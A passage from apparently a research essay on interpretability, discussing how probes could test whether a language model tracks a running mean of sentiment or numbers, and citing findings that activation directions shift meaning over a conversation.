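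A convincing test must distinguish a mean from quantities that usually correlate with it. In ordinary text, a probe trained to read the average sentiment so far would probably also work if the model stored only the total number of positive words or the sentiment of the last sentence. Adding neutral sentences would distinguish a mean from a total, because they lower the mean and leave the total unchanged. Reversing the order of the sentences would show whether only the most recent ones matter. None of the studies above runs these tests for sentiment, topic or the numbers in a text. Their closest result to a running mean of numbers is Haiku's unexplained estimate of the line width.

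Any such test also has to check that a direction means the same thing throughout a text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports experiments with directions linked to whether the model treats a question as factual. In an empty prompt, pushing the activations along such a direction biased the model towards treating all questions as factual. After a conversation about chakras, the same push had the opposite effect, but after one about consciousness it worked as expected. A probe fitted near the start of a text could therefore misread a feature later, even if the model tracked that feature correctly.
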